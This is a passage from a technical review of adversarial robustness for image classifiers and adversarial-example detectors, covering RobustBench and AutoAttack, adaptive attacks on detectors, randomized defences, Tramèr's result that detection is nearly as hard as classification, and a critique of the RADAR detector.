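The classes also overlap more in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST. Miller and colleagues' classifiers labelled 98.1% of MNIST images correctly but only 89.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Against FGSM attacks, their class-weighted detector had an AUROC of 0.989 on MNIST and 0.924 on CIFAR-10. Naturally ambiguous images account for some of the difference. At an overall false positive rate of 8.5%, the detector flagged 15.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the classifier mislabelled. Leaving out such images raised the AUROC of a simpler version from 0.876 to 0.916, so they don't explain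 the whole gap.

A large gain on MNIST may therefore shrink or vanish on photographs, as Lin and colleagues' gain under DeepFool did. But larger images aren't harder in every respect. Mu and colleagues' detector worked well on ImageNet, and the Lipschitz-margin detector had fewer false alarms there than on CIFAR-10 at the same L2 budget. A defence needs to be tested on the kind of image it will be used on.

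### Standardized scores for robust accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares how well networks classify images under attack at fixed perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, these budgets are 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) explain in *RobustBench* that they run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the figures developers report.

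The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
2. The same method with a loss based on the margin, divided by another gap between logits. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change this loss, so it can't hide errors from the attack.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
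4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that are still classified correctly after the previous ones, and robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after all four. The user doesn't have to choose a step size, which removes one common way of making an attack too weak by accident.

In an early version of the leaderboard, with entries up to November 2020, four published defences with clean accuracy of at least 89% had robust accuracy below 1.5%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the 46% in their paper, and the best network reached 65.87%.

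*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the best scores on CIFAR-10 were 75.28% under L∞, with 93.6% clean accuracy, and 87.28% under L2, with 95.51% clean accuracy. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Both top entries use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month before Bunzel's paper, instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first under L∞. That network and the top L∞ entry in *VanillaBench* both have the WideResNet-94-16 architecture.

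Lin et al. and Dang et al. reported some accuracies for combined training on CIFAR-10 that are higher than the leaderboard's best L∞ score, which adds to the doubts about the strength of their test attacks.

Bunzel also reports a baseline that many robustness papers omit, the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 networks was lower by an average of 7.6 points under L∞ and 3.5 points under L2. About half of the comparisons across all datasets use a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gaps were 7.9 and 4.0 points.

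A figure labelled "AutoAttack" may come from a reduced test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

RobustBench can rank a network trained on attacks and noise, but not most detectors built on such networks. It measures whether the label is correct and has no category for a flagged image. Croce and colleagues also exclude networks that use randomness at prediction time, because the outputs vary and random gradients weaken the standard attacks. This rule excludes randomized smoothing and networks with active noise layers but allows noise augmentation during training.

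Some permitted networks still need a custom attack. One network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by even more when a network has extra classes. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) tests an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with added "dummy" classes. The network had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that takes the dummy classes into account lowered this by 26.6 points in 100 steps, and to about 29.5% in 1,000 steps.

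## Detection when the attacker knows the defence

Testing a detector only with attacks on the classifier shows whether it catches those attacks, but not whether an attacker could evade it. In an extreme case, Lapid and colleagues trained detectors with six architectures on three datasets to recognize PGD images, and every detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on new PGD images. Against an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the average AUROC was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on SVHN and ImageNet. Guessing would give 0.5, and an AUROC of zero means the detector rates every attacked image as less suspicious than every clean one.

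According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a fair test requires the tester to design the attack after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. Only the threat model limits the attack, for example by setting a perturbation budget. If the designer changes the defence after the test, the old result no longer counts and the tester has to attack the new version.

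### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows its design and training method, but not its weights. The third knows everything, including the weights.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the first attacker, because the original tests used weak attacks. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. It caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, but with a false positive rate of 28%.

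The third attacker evaded all ten detectors but had to make larger changes to do so. The table gives the increase in the average L2 change for four of the detectors.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | 10% | under 5% |
| Network reading inner layers | not reported | 34% |
| Typicality of last-layer features | 86% | ineffective without an adaptive attack |
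| Variation under dropout | 80% | about five times as large |

Grosse and colleagues proposed the extra class. On MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner images when the attack was not designed to evade it, but an attack on the retrained network succeeded on every image. An attacker who lacked the weights and trained a copy on different data still succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an attacker unaware of it, flagging 40% of clean images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

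Some of the apparent successes depended on quirks of MNIST. One detector measured unusual activity in the directions in which the images vary least. On MNIST these directions mostly describe the border pixels, which are nearly always black in a clean digit and slightly grey in an attacked one. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference vanished. The typicality detector had a similar problem on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images looked more typical than their originals.

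### Averaging over a random defence

The dropout detector, which is closely related to the noise check, was the hardest to beat. It runs the network about 30 times, switching off a random part of it each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because its objective was too hard to optimize, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A revised attack, which accounted for many random settings of the network at once, fooled the MNIST system 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was robust. They still considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work.

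Randomised defences are easy to overrate because each run gives the attack a different gradient. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss by 0.1 per unit on average, but this slope varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, so an attack that follows single runs moves mostly at random. The average of 100 runs has the correct sign 84% of the time, and the average of 400 runs 98%. An attacker who has the weights can repeat the runs as often as needed, so testing with single runs is a mistake.

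In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that a published defence, ME-Net, had been tested with too few random draws, which overstated its robustness. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255, its adversarially trained version had 50% robust accuracy under an attack that used one random draw per step, but only 32% when the attack averaged over 40 draws. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40%, so ME-Net's preprocessing had made the network less robust.

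Measured robustness also depends on what the tester averages. A second defence blends each input with randomly chosen images. In its original evaluation, which averaged the finished images from several separate attacks, robust accuracy was about 57%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, robust accuracy fell to 43.9%, eliminating nearly all of the gain.

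Averaging over noise doesn't make an attack effective if it optimizes the wrong objective. Roth and colleagues averaged over noise when they tested their log-odds detector, but Hosseini and colleagues showed that they had still overestimated how well it worked. Tramèr and colleagues independently reduced its detection rate to 0%. The detector recognized images that were unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, but an attacker doesn't have to produce either kind.

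Randomness also makes the outcome of each attempt uncertain. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images only because of its random draws. If a detector has a 10% chance of missing an attacked image on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of missing it at least once in ten attempts. An evaluation of a noise check should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets. Using more noisy copies per decision makes the outcome more consistent but takes more computation per image.

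### Better tests that were still too weak

Designers responded to the criticism of 2017 by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

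One of the thirteen defences combined two checks so that each would catch attacks the other missed. The first adds Gaussian noise and flags an image if the network's probabilities change too much, which catches attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. The second counts the steps an attack needs to change the label again and flags images that need too many, which catches attacks that go far past the boundary. But the detector has to let clean images through, so it accepts a range between these two extremes, and attacked images can fall in that range too. Tramèr and colleagues found such images for every CIFAR-10 input they tried and reduced classification accuracy on ImageNet to below 1%, with no detections on either dataset.

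In the published test of this defence, PGD at one budget succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and more than 32% of the time with another. The two losses usually give results within a few points of each other, so the gap was a warning sign that the test was flawed. It arose because the designers' own version of PGD was missing a step.

Some of the defences, including ME-Net and a network with a deliberately erratic activation function, were less robust when combined with adversarial training than a network with adversarial training alone. A stronger attack reduced the second network's claimed robust accuracy after adversarial training from 50% to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this can happen when the attack used in training works poorly against the added component, because the network then trains on weak examples and never learns to resist strong ones. The same risk applies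 to any joint training in which noise stays active at prediction time. Salman and colleagues avoided it by averaging over noise within the training attack. If noise augmentation is used only during training, the resulting network has no randomness, so ordinary attacks can test it properly.

Tramèr and colleagues did not test their attack on the log-odds test against adversarially trained networks, the case that matters most for combining adversarial training with a noise check. The attack makes the scores of an attacked image resemble those of a clean image from another class. This had proved hard to do on adversarially trained networks in earlier work, so they expected the attack to fail there and asked whether a different adaptive attack would succeed.

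### What evaluators ask for

Carlini and Wagner asked detector designers to use strong iterative attacks, to test on more than MNIST, and to show that an attacker with full knowledge of the defence fails. They also asked for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector can be useless even when its overall accuracy looks good. Seven of the ten detectors they studied had no public code, so they asked designers to release it.

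Designers should also combine attacks image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends, counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If each of two attacks leaves 40% of images safe, but only 15% are safe from both, this method gives 15%, while taking the worse attack overall gives 40%.

Tramèr and colleagues added that no automatic tool can replace an attack built for the particular defence. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. They recommended moving results from non-adaptive attacks to an appendix. Practice still varies, and the 2026 noise check for medical images by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska had no adaptive test.

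### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A failed attack does not prove that a detector is robust. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. This result helps readers judge whether a robustness claim is believable before anyone attacks the detector.

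A detector is robust on a clean image x if it accepts x with the correct label and either flags or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Requiring it to accept x rules out a detector that flags everything.

The new classifier receives an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector flags x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The result is correct for the following reasons:

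1. If the detector accepts x̂ at once, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector flags x̂, the search can't come back empty. The clean original is within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted image, x′. It is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is at most ε from x.
4. The detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct.

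Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that works at ε. The detector flags any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attack moves an image x by up to ε and changes its label, the point halfway between the two images is close enough to x to keep the correct label and close enough to the attacked image to trigger the flag. Adversarial training therefore directly helps detection, since every image on which it makes the classifier robust at ε/2 becomes one on which detection works at ε. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. The trial attack of Zhang and colleagues is a fast approximation of the search for a differently labelled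 image, but over the full radius ε.

### What "inefficient" leaves open

The search in Tramèr's construction has to cover every image in a region with thousands of dimensions, and nobody can do that reliably for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't yield a usable classifier, so a practical detector could exist for a problem that has no practical robust classifier.

Tramèr argues that this possibility is unlikely to explain the published claims. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did and uses its extra computation only when it classifies an image, and nobody knows how to gain robustness by adding computation only at that stage. Adversarially trained networks reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images but fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. Robust classification does require impractical computation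 for some artificial problems, but probably not for natural images, since people easily recognize slightly altered photographs.

Certified defences closely match the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier kept 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector kept 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled, the classifier kept 33% at 8/255 and the detector kept 32% at 16/255.

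### Judging a claim

To apply the theorem, a reader adds up everything that can go wrong:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

Tramèr examines a CIFAR-10 detector with a 5% error rate on clean images. At an L2 budget of 4.0, it was claimed to miss up to 19% of adaptive attacks, with a false positive rate of up to 20%. These figures amount to at least 56% robust accuracy with detection, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier he knew of had 10%. On MNIST, the same detector was claimed to be robust at a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace one digit with another.

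Twelve of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr checked implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table gives three of the fourteen:

| Detector | Claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, about 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

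The last row shows that the method can give reason to doubt an implausible claim but can't confirm a plausible one. The claim for the log-odds test was modest enough to be plausible, but it was wrong, so plausible claims still need to be tested with an adaptive attack. The calculation also needs error rates measured at the same threshold, so it can't be applied to papers that report only AUROC.

### Adversarially training the detector

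If detectors fail because they have only been trained on attacks not designed to evade them, one remedy is to train them on attacks that are. An early attempt at this was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2020. Its designers trained one detector per class to reject altered images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attacks reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Both results are lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. More attack steps and restarts reduced accuracy by only about one further percentage point, so the detectors had some robustness.

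Lapid and colleagues' method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network that labels each image benign or adversarial. With φ for the detector's weights, J for the classifier's loss and H for the detector's loss, the objective is

min_φ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ( J(x + δ, y) + H(φ, x + δ, adversarial) ) ]

The attack searches for a change to the image that fools both the classifier and the detector, but training adjusts only the detector. Each batch contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Lapid and colleagues recompute the attacks as the detector changes, whereas Grosse and colleagues computed theirs once, against a discarded network. The detector trains for 20 passes through the data on ordinary PGD images, then for another 20 on adaptive ones.

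Changing an image to increase one part of the objective can reduce the other, which makes a simple sum hard to maximize. Lapid and colleagues therefore used two existing attacks, OPGD and SPGD, that keep progress on one goal from undoing progress on the other. They trained on OPGD and tested on both. The table gives averages over six architectures at an L∞ budget of 16/255. The success rate is the share of OPGD attacks that fooled both networks at a false positive rate of 5%.

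| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

The results under SPGD were nearly the same. Most detectors also kept an AUROC of at least 0.99 when paired with a classifier they had not been trained with. At a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, RADAR stopped 99.8% of OPGD attacks and ContraNet stopped 89.8%, while three older detectors stopped none.

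Lapid and colleagues say their method avoids the usual loss of clean accuracy because the classifier doesn't change. The classifier's labels are the same, but at this threshold the system withholds its answer on 5% of clean images.

Tramèr's calculation gives reason to be cautious about RADAR's results. The VGG-16 classifier mislabels 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the false positive rate is 5%, and the reported success rate of attacks rounds to zero. Together these figures amount to about 89% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, which by Tramèr's calculation implies a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best figure on RobustBench in July 2026 was 75.28%. Either RADAR makes a large advance in robust classification possible, or a stronger attack would find more failures.

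The test results suggest that the second explanation is correct. Attacks succeeded more often at smaller budgets, up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with at most 6% at 16/255. An attacker with a large budget can still make a small change, so the true success rate can't fall as the budget grows. At least one detector therefore has a failure rate of 17% or more at 16/255, and the attack used there didn't find those failures. Training at the larger budget may have taught the detectors to recognize large changes better than small ones.

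Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attack's loss dropped to zero within a few steps before adversarial training, but levelled off at a high value afterwards. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking would look the same. They don't mention using random restarts or a gradient-free attack, either of which could help tell the two apart. All of these results come from their own tests.

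RADAR also trains without noise augmentation, and Lapid and colleagues don't report how often it flags harmless noisy images. Adding noisy copies labelled "benign" to each batch would be a direct way to combine adversarial training with noise augmentation in a detector.
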